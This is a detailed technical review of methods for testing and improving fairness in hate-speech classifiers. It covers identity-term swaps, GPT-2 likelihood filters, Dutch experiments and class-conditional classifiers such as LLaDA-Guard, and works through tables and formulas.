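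Whether a classifier should give a sentence and its swapped version similar scores depends on the sentence. "Girls tend to be softer than boys" is a stereotype but hardly hate speech, and it would still not be hate speech with another group in place of "girls", so the gap between the scores should be small. If a post is hateful only because it applies a degrading stereotype to one group, a harmless swapped version should get a much lower score. StereoSet contains many sentences of the milder kind. When Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on its stereotypes, it labeled 59% as positive, a class that also included neutral sentences. Without hate speech labels for the swapped versions, the average gap across StereoSet can't show whether a classifier distinguishes the two cases correctly.

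The results don't support the claim that the method respects asymmetry. On Gab, the filter reduced the gap by 66% on stereotyped pairs and by 56% on neutral ones. On Stormfront, the reductions were 56% and 54%. A classifier that had learned to equalise only symmetric pairs should show a larger reduction on neutral pairs. By the 2020 standard, the untreated classifier is the best in the 2021 table for Gab, with a gap of 2.22.

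The exemption may have had so little effect because of how networks represent words. When Garg and colleagues exempted toxic comments, their classifier still equalised them because its vectors for the identity terms had become nearly interchangeable. Any filter could have a similar problem, since leaving a pair out of training doesn't protect it if the network learns from thousands of other pairs that the same two terms are equivalent.

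A more direct test would collect posts whose hatefulness depends on the group and count how many each classifier still detects. Neither version of the study reports such a test. The F1 figures show that the filtered classifiers still detect hate speech about as well overall, but these posts could be too few to affect F1 much.

### A rule with a direction and no upper limit

Another problem is that the inequality in the filter's third step sets only a lower limit on probability, although the team describes the kept swaps as those closest to the original. The filter therefore rejects a swap that makes a sentence slightly less probable but keeps one that makes it hundreds of times more probable.

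Consider again "[GROUP] should go back to their country", with illustrative log-likelihoods for four groups.

| Group in the original post | Log-likelihood | Swaps that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Moroccans | −25.2 | None |
| Turks | −25.3 | Moroccans |
| Germans | −26.4 | Moroccans, Turks |
| Women | −31.0 | Moroccans, Turks, Germans |

The swap from "Moroccans" to "Turks" fails by 0.1, although the two sentences are almost equally probable and should clearly get the same label. The swap from "women" to "Moroccans" makes the sentence about 330 times as probable but still passes. It also closely resembles the swap between "Mexicans" and "women", which the team gives as an example of a swap that changes the label.

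For any two versions with different likelihoods, the filter allows the swap in exactly one direction. The training penalty, |g(x) − g(x′)|, is symmetric, so it pulls the two logits together whichever sentence was the original. Whether the classifier must treat Moroccans and Germans alike in this sentence therefore depends on which version someone posted. If the training data contained all four posts, all six pairs would be penalized, and the filter would have excluded nothing.

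The direction of the likelihood comparison is most damaging when the original sentence is harmless. In the asymmetric pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", GPT-2 presumably assigns the first sentence a higher probability, because people write it far more often. If the original is "That's so straight", the swap to "gay" passes the filter, and the penalty pulls the insult's score towards that of the harmless sentence, so the classifier learns to miss the insult. The filter prevents this only when the insult is the original.

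The direction makes more sense for hateful originals. If annotators have labelled an insult to an unusual target as hateful, the same insult aimed at a group that often suffers it will usually be at least as hateful, so the two versions can share a label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this case as an advantage of their method, which equalises outputs for hateful posts and their "more stereotypical counterfactuals". For harmless posts, they mention only the need to remove improbable sentences, because these might add noise.

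The filter therefore uses one threshold for two purposes. It should reject swaps that make a sentence much less probable, to remove nonsense, and swaps that make it much more probable, to avoid pairing harmless posts with insults. A rule with limits on both sides, such as |log P(x) − log P(x′)| ≤ ε, would do both and would give the same answer whichever sentence comes first. With ε = 0.5, only Moroccans and Turks would form a pair in the example. Choosing ε would require pairs that people have judged, and the rule would still reject some good pairs because of differences in word frequency.

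### A biased model as the judge of fairness

GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit and absorbed their prejudices. Using its likelihoods to decide which sentences a classifier must treat alike looks circular, because those prejudices would then limit where the classifier has to be fair. The more strongly the training text associates a group with a topic, the fewer swaps pass the likelihood test for posts that connect the two, and the less the penalty requires equal treatment for those posts.

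Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reply that they use the bias on purpose, whereas most research tries to remove stereotypes from language models. A system has to learn stereotypes to recognise stereotyped hate speech, and they want classifiers to learn them in order to protect the groups that such speech targets.

This is a reasonable answer to the general objection. A human moderator also has to know a stereotype to recognise a post that relies on it, and knowing it doesn't mean endorsing it. But removing stereotypes from language models would make them less useful for this purpose. A model without any associations would assign a sentence the same probability whichever group it named, and because the rule admits ties, every swap would pass the filter.

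The reply also requires GPT-2 to be good at finding stereotypes, and the evidence for this is thin. The preprint cites StereoSet for GPT-2's high performance in detecting them. But StereoSet's overall score is higher for models that don't prefer stereotypes, and the smallest GPT-2 had the best overall score of any single model on the test set partly because its preference was mild. Nadeem and colleagues report that it preferred the stereotype to the anti-stereotype in 60.4% of cases when both were options within a sentence, and in 52.3% when they were separate follow-up sentences, while guessing would give 50%. As a detector, it would be wrong in about four cases out of ten even on the easier task.

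The team's standard example, the association between Muslims and terrorism, is a particularly doubtful case. "Terrorist" appeared in 20% of the stereotypes that StereoSet's crowd workers wrote about Muslims. Yet a combination of BERT and two larger versions of GPT-2 gave the stereotype about Muslims a higher probability than the alternative only 46.6% of the time, slightly less often than chance, and Nadeem and colleagues could not explain why. The filter's assumption could still hold, because StereoSet changes the description while the filter changes the group. A model could assign "peaceful" a higher probability than "terrorist" after "Muslim" and still assign "Muslim" a higher probability than "Buddhist" in a sentence about terrorism. But the team did not test this example separately.

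Even a perfect detector of stereotypes would leave a risk of false alarms on harmless posts. Suppose a news report says that the police have charged a Muslim man with planning an attack. If GPT-2 assigns the sentence the highest probability with "Muslim", no swap passes, and the penalty does not discourage the classifier from scoring this report higher than the same report about a Christian. The team's reply covers hateful posts, where the association between a group and a topic helps the classifier, but the same association can cause a false alarm in a harmless post. In tests on *New York Times* articles, false-alarm rates became more even across groups overall, but the team chose those articles for the identity terms they contained, not for topics that people associate with a group.

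## The assumption that likelihood tracks fluency and meaning

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe the swaps that pass their likelihood filter as plausible in real posts, similar in meaning to the original and faithful to its hate speech label. But GPT-2 supplies only the probability of a sentence. Anyone who picks pairs by that probability assumes that a more probable sentence is more grammatical, sounds more natural, stays closer to the original's meaning and is more likely to deserve the same label.

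Each of these claims is true of some swaps and false of others. In the table, the swapped version is always more probable, so every swap would pass the filter.

| Claim about the swapped version | Original | Swapped version | True here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is more grammatical | "The moon emerge" | "The moon emerges" | Yes |
| | "The moons emerge" | "The moon emerge" | No |
| It sounds more natural | "Coming out as young" | "Coming out as gay" | Yes |
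| | "Coming out as female" | "Coming out as young" | No |
| It stays close in meaning | "She is lesbian" | "She is gay" | Yes |
| | "She is lesbian" | "She is old" | No |
| It deserves the same label | "Hispanics should go back to their countries" | "Mexicans should go back to their countries" | Yes |
| | "That's so straight" | "That's so gay" | No |

Two of the failures come from experiments. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge". In Dutch, replacing "female" with "young" passed a likelihood filter. The other rows are based on assumptions about what a good English model would find more probable.

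The claim about labels can also fail the other way, when an improbable swap deserves the same label. Bauer and colleagues begin their Dutch study with the sentences "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers", which they say a fair classifier should treat as equally hateful. People in the Netherlands presumably write the second sentence much less often, in which case the likelihood filter used later in the study would reject the swap from the first to the second.

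### Grammar and message in one number

Hu and colleagues explain why probability is an unreliable sign of grammar. Let m be the message that a writer wants to convey, and let g be 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

summed over all messages and both values of g. A grammatical sentence gets nearly all its probability from the one message it expresses, so log P(s) ≈ log P(m). A version s′ with one error gets most of its probability from writers who meant the same thing and slipped, so log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c. Here ε is the small probability of an error and c is roughly constant.

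When linguists test a model's grammar, they use pairs such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge", which express the same message. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the message's log-probability, log P(m), and leaves the effect of the error. A counterfactual swap deliberately changes the message, so the difference also includes the change in the message's probability, which can outweigh an error. For example, suppose a wrong ending makes a sentence 50 times less probable, which lowers its log-likelihood by 3.9. If the new group is 100 times more probable in that context, the swap adds 4.6, so the ungrammatical counterfactual still scores 0.7 higher than the original and passes. Similarly, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

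Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The likelihoods of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation weakened as the two sentences diverged in meaning. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3 70B scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of the English pairs. When the team pooled all the sentences, the chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 75%, even with corrections for length and word frequency. A swapped sentence shares most of its words with the original but has a different message, so the filter probably judges grammar no more accurately than the models did on the English pairs.

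Likelihood also partly matches people's judgements of how acceptable a sentence is. In both English and Chinese, sentence pairs that differed more in likelihood also tended to differ more in human ratings. In English, this correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

### What passed the filter in Dutch

Bauer and colleagues ran the most detailed test of a likelihood filter outside English. They started from a public set of Dutch social media comments labeled as appropriate, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Of these comments, 2,649 contained at least one of the 85 identity terms on their list. The team made swapped versions in four ways. The first two used a language model, with one asking for five versions of each comment without the term list and the other asking for seven with it. The third swapped terms only within the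 same category and word class. The fourth tried every term on the list and applied the likelihood filter, which let through 49,104 sentences, about a fifth of the possible swaps.

Bauer and colleagues print three examples of faulty sentences that passed:

| Original | Version that passed | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "volwassen mensen" (adult people) | "jong mensen" (young people) | The adjective lacks its ending; "jonge" would be correct |
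| "zielige allochtoon" (pitiful immigrant) | "zielige Turks" (pitiful Turkish) | An adjective replaces a noun; "Turk" would be correct |
| "uit de kast komen als vrouw" (coming out as female) | "uit de kast komen als jong" (coming out as young) | Nobody uses the phrase this way |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the method does not create realistic sentences in Dutch. The examples show that faults get through, but they don't report how many of the 49,104 sentences have one.

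The term list caused part of the problem. To keep the list simple, the team entered each adjective in one form and left out plural nouns. The original was correct because "volwassen" never takes an ending. "Jong" needs one before a plural noun, but "jonge" was not on the list. The list did include "jongere", which gives the correct "jongere mensen" (younger people). But the filter compares each version only with the original, so a faulty version can pass even when a correct one is available.

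Bauer and colleagues note that English adjectives don't change with the noun, so this error can't occur in English, though related ones can. Tokpo and Calders (2024) found that word-list substitution in English had produced "he taught herself" and turned a bachelor's and master's degree into a "Spinster and Mistresses degree". Hu and colleagues describe a similar conflict between "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The first is grammatical, but a model may assign the second a higher likelihood because "he" is far more common in writing than "Cordelia".

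### Did the model know Dutch?

These failures are strong evidence against the method only if the language model knew Dutch. Bauer and colleagues write that they used "the pre-trained GPT-2 model", which normally refers to OpenAI's original model. They would probably have said so if they had used a Dutch version, since they name BERTje, the Dutch model behind their classifier. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the original GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages. OpenAI removed non-English pages from that collection, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*.

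The published tallies are also consistent with the use of an English model. Gender words make up 39% of the identity terms in the original comments but only 10% of those in the swaps that passed, which is close to their share of the term list (8 of 85). A model that could use the context should often have given higher likelihoods to swaps between gender words, as GPT-2 tended to do for swaps within a category in English posts. This evidence is indirect, because "man" and "vrouw" (woman) are common words, and comments that contain them may have had few swaps that passed.

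The team could have used a Dutch model. *As Good as New* (2020) had already adapted GPT-2 to Dutch and Italian by relearning its vocabulary while keeping the rest of the network. *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, 2025) tested this model and a larger GPT-2 trained from scratch on Dutch. The test used 8,400 pairs, each with a correct Dutch sentence and a minimally different faulty one. The larger model gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 92% of pairs.

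This suggests that a Dutch model would have rejected more of the faulty swaps. It would not necessarily have rejected 92% of them, because the two sentences in these pairs mean nearly the same thing, whereas an identity swap changes the meaning. Bauer and colleagues probably used the English model. If so, their examples mainly show that a filter needs a model of the right language, and are weak evidence of how well likelihood tracks grammar in a language the model has learned.

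### Flawed pairs, better fairness scores

Bauer and colleagues trained their baseline classifier further on each of the four sets of swapped sentences, then tested the baseline and the four resulting classifiers on their toxic and non-toxic Dutch templates. The set from the likelihood filter gave the best overall fairness results, despite its faults.

| Further training on | Sentences | Gap, toxic templates | Gap, non-toxic templates | Average gap | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
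|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | – | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Rewrites without the term list | 15,175 | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Rewrites with the term list | 21,562 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Same-category swaps | 20,393 | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Swaps that passed the likelihood filter | 49,104 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

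The gaps are counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gaps in labels. The demographic parity difference is the largest difference between categories of identity terms in how often the classifier flags a sentence. The equalized odds difference is normally the largest difference between categories in either the share of toxic sentences the classifier catches or the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags.

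The average gap fell from 0.24 to 0.10 only because false alarms on the harmless templates almost disappeared. On toxic templates, the gap nearly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.20. It rose from 0.02 to 0.22 for religions and from 0.05 to 0.18 for sexual orientations, and fell only for skin colour, from 0.31 to 0.11. For all four retrained classifiers, the demographic parity difference is half the equalized odds difference. Half the templates are toxic, so this ratio would be expected if the remaining differences between categories came entirely from missed attacks.

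Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic sentences may have caused the larger gap on toxic templates by adding noise. Their own results are evidence against this being the main cause. They judged the language model's rewrites to be closer to correct Dutch than the filtered swaps, yet both sets of rewrites increased that gap further.

A change in how readily the classifier flags text explains the pattern better. On the ordinary test data, the baseline caught 91% of the offensive comments, but only 63% of its "offensive" labels were correct. After training on the filtered swaps, it caught 81%, and 77% of those labels were correct. A classifier that flags almost every toxic sentence has little room for differences between groups. If it flags a share p of the versions of each template, two random versions get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). Under that simplification, a gap of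 0.11 means that it flags about 94% of the toxic sentences, and a gap of 0.20 means about 89%. The retrained classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks, and which ones it misses depends partly on the group.

The filtered swaps may have done best because the filter supplied more than twice as many sentences as any other method. Bauer and colleagues accept that extra data may account for part of the improvement in classification, and they leave experiments with sets of equal size to future work. Quantity can't explain all of the results, because the smallest set gave the second-best average gap. But without a control that uses 49,104 random swaps, the results don't show whether selecting by likelihood contributed anything.

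The test may also favour the filtered swaps because its sentences contain similar grammatical errors. It puts all 85 uninflected terms into every template, even when the phrase needs a noun or an ending. A classifier trained on phrases like "jong mensen" and "zielige Turks" has seen more of these errors than one trained on cleaner Dutch. Small gaps on these templates therefore don't guarantee equal treatment in well-formed sentences.

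In ordinary classification, the filter appears to outperform the rewrites because the paper compares two different kinds of average. Its summary gives an F1 of 0.79 for the filtered swaps and 0.61 for both sets of rewrites, and Bauer and colleagues infer that the rewrites might introduce noise. The separate results for the four labels show that the 0.61 is an average that weights each label equally, while the 0.79 apparently gives common labels more weight. When all labels are weighted equally, all five classifiers score between 0.61 and 0.63.

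### Whose language the model learned

An English model scoring Dutch text is an extreme case of a problem that also arises within one language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured how well a model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted two sets of tweets. Its loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token, was 5.53 for tweets in African-American English and 4.77 for tweets in English more typical of white Americans. The difference of 0.76 means the average token in the first set was less than half as probable. Only 0.07% of the documents in the training data were in African-American English, which Welbl and colleagues consider the likely reason for the gap. The tweets may differ in subject too, so dialect may not account for all of it. But a low likelihood clearly doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical or unnatural to the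 people who write that way.

The filter avoids part of this problem because it compares two versions of the same post. If unfamiliar spelling makes both versions equally improbable, the penalty cancels, but not when the identity term itself is informal. Bauer and colleagues' list contains both "marokkaan" and "mocro", a slang word for a Moroccan. With a model trained on little slang, the filter will tend to accept swaps from "mocro" to the standard word and reject swaps in the other direction, even in posts where the writer's friends would say "mocro". Unfamiliar spelling may also keep the model from using the rest of the sentence, in which case the comparison depends mostly on how common the terms are.

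Replacing GPT-2 with a model trained on text filtered for abuse, to avoid GPT-2's prejudices, could make this worse. When Welbl and colleagues removed documents that a toxicity classifier had scored as toxic from a model's training data, the loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on other tweets. The original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after the filtering it did worse on the text about women than on the text about men. The classifier was more likely to label tweets in African-American English as toxic, and it often reacted to identity terms, so the filtering probably removed harmless text by and about these groups. A low likelihood from such a model could therefore partly reflect the errors of the kind of classifier that the tester wants to examine.

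Welbl and colleagues also warn against trusting small differences in loss. Suppose a filter on a model's output blocks 99% of texts about female actors. For texts of 100 tokens, this raises the loss by at most −log(0.01) ÷ 100, or 0.046 per token, which is much smaller than the gap between the two sets of tweets. So although a large difference in likelihood can reveal a bias, a small one doesn't rule it out.

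### Checks that would help

A model trained on the language and, if possible, the style of the posts is the first requirement. For Dutch, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues list several, and the largest did no better than GPT-2. They also advise correcting for word frequency with the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR):

SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − Σ log p(wᵢ)) ÷ n,

where p(wᵢ) is how often token wᵢ occurs in general and n is the number of tokens. This removes much of the advantage that a common identity term has over a rare one. It costs little accuracy: with SLOR, the large Dutch GPT-2 preferred the correct sentence in 91% of pairs instead of 92%. Its scores for single sentences rose with the ratings that native speakers gave them, but among ungrammatical sentences the link was very weak. A tester can't rely on such scores to pick the least bad of several broken swaps.

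Grammar needs a separate check, because a sentence with a grammatical error can still have a high likelihood if its message is probable. The term list should contain every form of each word, so that a program using part-of-speech tags can select the form that fits. In the Dutch phrase "jong mensen", it would detect an adjective before a plural noun and replace "jong" with "jonge". For English pairs, the program would also have to change "herself" when it changes "she".

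Same-category swaps prevent changes such as "lesbian" to "old", but the number of swaps in each category needs balancing. In Bauer and colleagues' data, 73% of the same-category swaps inserted a term for nationality or origin and only 2% a term for religion, because the list of nationality and origin terms was much longer. This imbalance may be one reason the method had the worst group fairness of the four. A tester could draw the same number of swaps from each category, or give the smaller categories more weight in training.

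Human raters should judge whether two sentences deserve the same label separately from whether the sentence is grammatical and natural, much as Fryer and colleagues' raters did, because a fluent swap can still turn a harmless remark into an insult. A random sample of 400 of the 49,104 sentences would be enough to estimate the faulty share to within about five percentage points, although comparing groups would require larger samples. The raters should know the dialects in the sample, or they may reject the same sentences the model does.

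Replacing the raters with language models saves money but tends to remove difficult pairs. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested this on 756 of the Dutch pairs that native speakers had rated. The automatic check flagged 50 pairs that the human ratings supported. Ten language models scored 13.4 percentage points lower on these 50 than on the pairs that the ratings supported and the check accepted. Average accuracy was nearly the same whether people or models filtered the pairs, so the loss would be easy to overlook. In a fairness test, the discarded pairs could have unusual wording or mention groups that rarely appear, which is where a classifier is most likely to fail.

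## Classifiers that decide by comparing likelihoods

A likelihood filter is a separate network from the classifier it serves, whereas a class-conditional classifier decides by comparing the text's likelihood under each label. For a class-conditional classifier, an exact formula relates the log-likelihood differences between the texts in a counterfactual pair to the difference in the classifier's output.

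### From two likelihoods to a probability

For a text x, the score is

s(x) = log P(x | hateful) − log P(x | not hateful).

Bayes' rule turns this into the log odds that the text is hateful:

log [P(hateful | x) ÷ P(not hateful | x)] = s(x) + log [P(hateful) ÷ P(not hateful)].

The last term reflects how common hate speech is. If the two labels are equally common, the term is zero, the score is the classifier's logit, and the probability of "hateful" is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s(x)). The prompted classifiers described below assume the labels are equally common, although hate speech is usually rarer. In Dixon and colleagues' data, 9.6% of comments are toxic, so the term is −2.2. The score above which a comment counts as probably toxic would then rise from zero to 2.2.

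### The gap on a pair

For a counterfactual pair x and x′, the term for how common the labels are is the same in both sentences and drops out. Rearranging what remains gives

s(x) − s(x′) = [log P(x | hateful) − log P(x′ | hateful)] − [log P(x | not hateful) − log P(x′ | not hateful)].

The gap between the classifier's outputs for two sentences, in logits, is the difference in their log-likelihoods under "hateful" minus the difference under "not hateful". For example, the two sentences could be "My new neighbours are Muslim" and "My new neighbours are Catholic", with illustrative numbers and equally common labels.

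| | Muslim | Catholic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood given "hateful" | −21.0 | −22.9 | 1.9 |
| Log-likelihood given "not hateful" | −22.0 | −22.4 | 0.4 |
| Score | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability of "hateful" | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Both sentences are harmless, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier flags the one about Muslims. If 9.6% of posts were hateful and the classifier used that rate as its prior, the probabilities would be 0.22 and 0.06. The classifier would then flag neither sentence, but the gap in logits would still be 1.5.

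Suppose that replacing "Catholic" with "Zoroastrian", a much rarer word, lowers the log-likelihood by 3.0 under both labels, to −25.9 and −25.4. The sentence is now 20 times less probable, but its score is still −0.5 because both log-likelihoods fell by the same amount.

Anything that changes the probability by the same factor under both labels cancels in this way, whether it is the rarity of a name, an extra token or a clumsy phrase. If the factors differ, the effect cancels only partly. For example, if the hateful posts in the training data contain more spelling and grammar mistakes than the harmless ones, a swap that introduces such a mistake will look more hateful than a correct one.

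Comparing likelihoods doesn't remove the imbalance that misleads ordinary classifiers. In Dixon and colleagues' data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.235% of the others. A class-conditional model with these rates would add log 12.8, or about 2.5, to the score of any comment containing the word. It would add nothing for "atheist", which was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

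A log-likelihood difference that isn't conditioned on a label mixes the two conditional differences. If P(x) is the classifier's own probability of the text, averaged over the labels, the unconditional difference always lies between the two conditional ones. The table assumes equally common labels and a comparison sentence with a score of −0.5.

| Difference given "hateful" | Difference given "not hateful" | Output gap | Unconditional difference |
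|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The pair with the largest unconditional difference has no output gap, while the pair with almost no unconditional difference has a gap large enough to change the classification. A single unconditional difference therefore does not show whether a classifier is biased. A difference computed with an outside model such as GPT-2 is even less closely related to the output gap, because it need not lie between the classifier's two class-conditional differences.

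### Why the formula can fail for verdict classifiers

A verdict classifier reads the text first and then predicts the label. One could also use the same network to compute the probability of the text after each label, but Bayes' rule relates these probabilities to the classifier's predictions only if they all come from one joint distribution over texts and labels.

Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use a counting argument to show that a left-to-right model's predictions always define exactly one distribution over sequences. But a post followed by "hateful" and "hateful" followed by the same post are different sequences, so the model can still treat them inconsistently. Training it to give good verdicts doesn't guarantee consistency either.

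Masked models can give inconsistent probabilities even for a single sequence, because the conditional probabilities they estimate need not all fit one distribution. *CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example in which multiplying the estimates for a two-word sentence yields 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in one order and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the other, although both products should equal the sentence's probability. In real models the inconsistencies are smaller but common. Young and colleagues calculated one of RoBERTa's probabilities from seven related ones and compared it with the model's direct estimate. The two typically differed by a factor of about 2.3.

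*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured a related inconsistency in Gemma-2-2B, a left-to-right model. It compared the log odds of "mammal" after "A poodle is a kind of" with the log odds of "yes" when the model was asked whether a poodle is a mammal. The correlation was 0.76 over many such questions and 0.58 on a task about synonyms. In one case, the model gave "fruit" as the most likely continuation of a sentence about what kind of thing olives are, but answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. Further training raised the correlation on the first task to 0.94 but made the yes-or-no answers somewhat less accurate.

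These tasks show that a tester can't rely on text likelihoods to compute a verdict classifier's output gap. They concern word meanings rather than hate speech, so they don't show how large the mismatch would be for a moderation model.

### Prompting GPT-2 for both likelihoods

*Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) was an early attempt to detect toxic text this way. Wang and Chang used GPT-2 without further training and gave it two prompts, one to write a text containing a certain kind of toxic content and the other to write a text without it. They computed the log-likelihood of the post after each prompt and chose the label whose prompt made the post more probable. In a variant, they also gave the model a few unlabelled posts from the same dataset as examples of the style.

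They compared the method with a list of toxic words and with a verdict prompt, which is a yes-or-no question put to GPT-2. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores. SBIC and HateXplain are collections of social media posts, and Civility comes from a 2019 competition on offensive language.

| Macro-F1 | SBIC | HateXplain | Civility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
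| Word list | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no question | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Comparing likelihoods | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Comparing likelihoods, with sample posts | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Wang and Chang conclude that comparing likelihoods works better than asking a yes-or-no question. Without the sample posts, however, it did better on only one of the three datasets, and they report no result for the yes-or-no question with sample posts. On Civility, the word list beat every other method. These results are now of historical interest, since GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and every method performed close to chance.

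The wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the choice of method. On HateXplain, a prompt pair that mentioned ethnic slurs and insults to Black people scored 0.54, while asking for "hatespeech" scored 0.43 and asking for offensive or toxic content scored 0.39. The yes-or-no question was just as sensitive to wording. On SBIC, its score fell from 0.55 to 0.35 when the question listed more adjectives.

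The best HateXplain prompt raises a fairness problem because naming Black people in a prompt presumably makes any text about them more probable, including harmless text. Wang and Chang named the group in both prompts, so much of this effect should cancel. If only the "hateful" prompt had named the group, the full effect would have counted toward the score, and harmless posts about Black people would have looked hateful.

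In their discussion of ethics, Wang and Chang claim that methods without labelled training data are less biased against minority groups, because the model has no labels from which to learn to connect a group's name with toxicity. They ran no identity-swap test to support this, and the argument covers only one source of bias. GPT-2 also has prejudices from its training text, which a prompt asking for toxic text may bring out. Wang and Chang also accept that posts by one demographic group could be wrongly flagged more often than posts by another.

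Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *Gen-Z*, made the method less dependent on wording. They wrote a description for each label, such as one saying that a Reddit post contains hate speech about race, had ChatGPT paraphrase it, and added up the probabilities of the text given each of up to ten versions. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, macro-F1 on the hate speech dataset HS18 was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a single description per label and at most 0.39 for the six methods that predict the label from the text. The variation between runs also fell by two thirds.

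On four subsets of another dataset, Ethos, macro-F1 ranged from 0.56 for hate about national origin to 0.70 for hate about religion. This spread doesn't measure bias, because the subsets contain different posts.

### Training a model for each label

A developer with labelled posts can train a model to write in the style of each class. Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues found that such models learn faster from few examples than models that predict the label directly, but make more errors once both have plenty of data (*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2017).

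Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) come closest to a fairness test in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. They trained a small left-to-right network from scratch on the Civil Comments dataset, replacing the marker at the start of each comment with one for its label. They report accuracy on all comments and on the group where the classifier did worst.

| Model | Accuracy, all comments (%) | Accuracy, worst group (%) |
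|---|---|---|
| Same network, trained to predict the label | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Encoder, ordinary training | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Encoder, equal numbers of each label | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Class-conditional network | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The class-conditional network improves performance on the worst group by 26 points over the same network trained to predict labels. It improves on the best encoder by only 3 points, and it misclassifies an additional tenth of all comments. A moderator who cares about the worst-served group could reasonably prefer the encoder trained on balanced labels.

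Li and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the gain. A network that predicts labels can get most comments right by relying on a shortcut, such as a group's name, and it then learns little more from those comments. A class-conditional network has to predict every word, so it keeps learning from the rest of the comment. To check that the benefit didn't come merely from modelling text, they trained the label-predicting network to predict the words as well. Its accuracy on the worst group hardly changed, at 35.4%.

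They also studied artificial data with one reliable feature and one shortcut. The class-conditional method ignored the shortcut as long as the reliable feature agreed closely with the label. When they made that feature noisier, the method did worse than its rival. In hate speech data, where annotators disagree and definitions vary, the meaning of a post may well be a noisy predictor of its label, so the method's advantage could be smaller there than in tasks with cleaner labels.

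Kasa and colleagues report less favourable results. They replaced random tokens and measured what share they had to replace to lower F1 by a tenth, averaged over their nine datasets. The figure was 28.9% for their largest class-conditional model and 32.2% for an encoder of the same depth. When they deleted tokens instead, the figures were 37.8% and 51.1%. Random edits are much cruder than identity swaps, but these results give no reason to assume that scoring every word makes a classifier steadier when one word changes.

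*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) also provides direct evidence that labelled toxicity data can distort text likelihoods. It tested several methods that use such data to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language. One method lowered the probability of the average token by a factor of 2.1 in harmless tweets written in English typical of white Americans, and by a factor of 4.3 in harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

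If a classifier's "not hateful" condition behaved like that, it would assign less probability to harmless posts about minorities, and the classifier would score them as more hateful. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias they found to the kind of imbalance that Dixon and colleagues found in labelled data, and they expect prompts and label-conditioned models to show the same kind of bias. However, they compared different tweets and did not build a classifier from the likelihoods.

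### LLaDA-Guard

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, the most developed class-conditional moderation model. LLaDA-Guard judges whether a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's response, is safe. It builds on LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right.

To score a text, LLaDA-Guard puts the label "unsafe" next to it, hides about 15% of the text's tokens and computes how probable the hidden tokens are. It scales the result up to the length of the text, averages over three random choices of hidden tokens, and repeats the procedure with the label "safe". The difference between the two averages is the score. These averages only approximate log-likelihoods, but the formula for the gap on a pair still holds because it only requires the score to be a difference between two numbers.

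Lek and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 examples, 29% from the WildGuardMix dataset and 71% from Aegis 2.0. Their training penalty has two parts. The first is the ordinary penalty for a wrong verdict, applied to the score. The second penalizes the model for giving the text a low probability under its true label, so that both likelihoods stay fitted to real text. The first part allows shortcuts, because if a group's name occurs mostly in unsafe examples, the model can reduce the penalty by making that name more probable under "unsafe".

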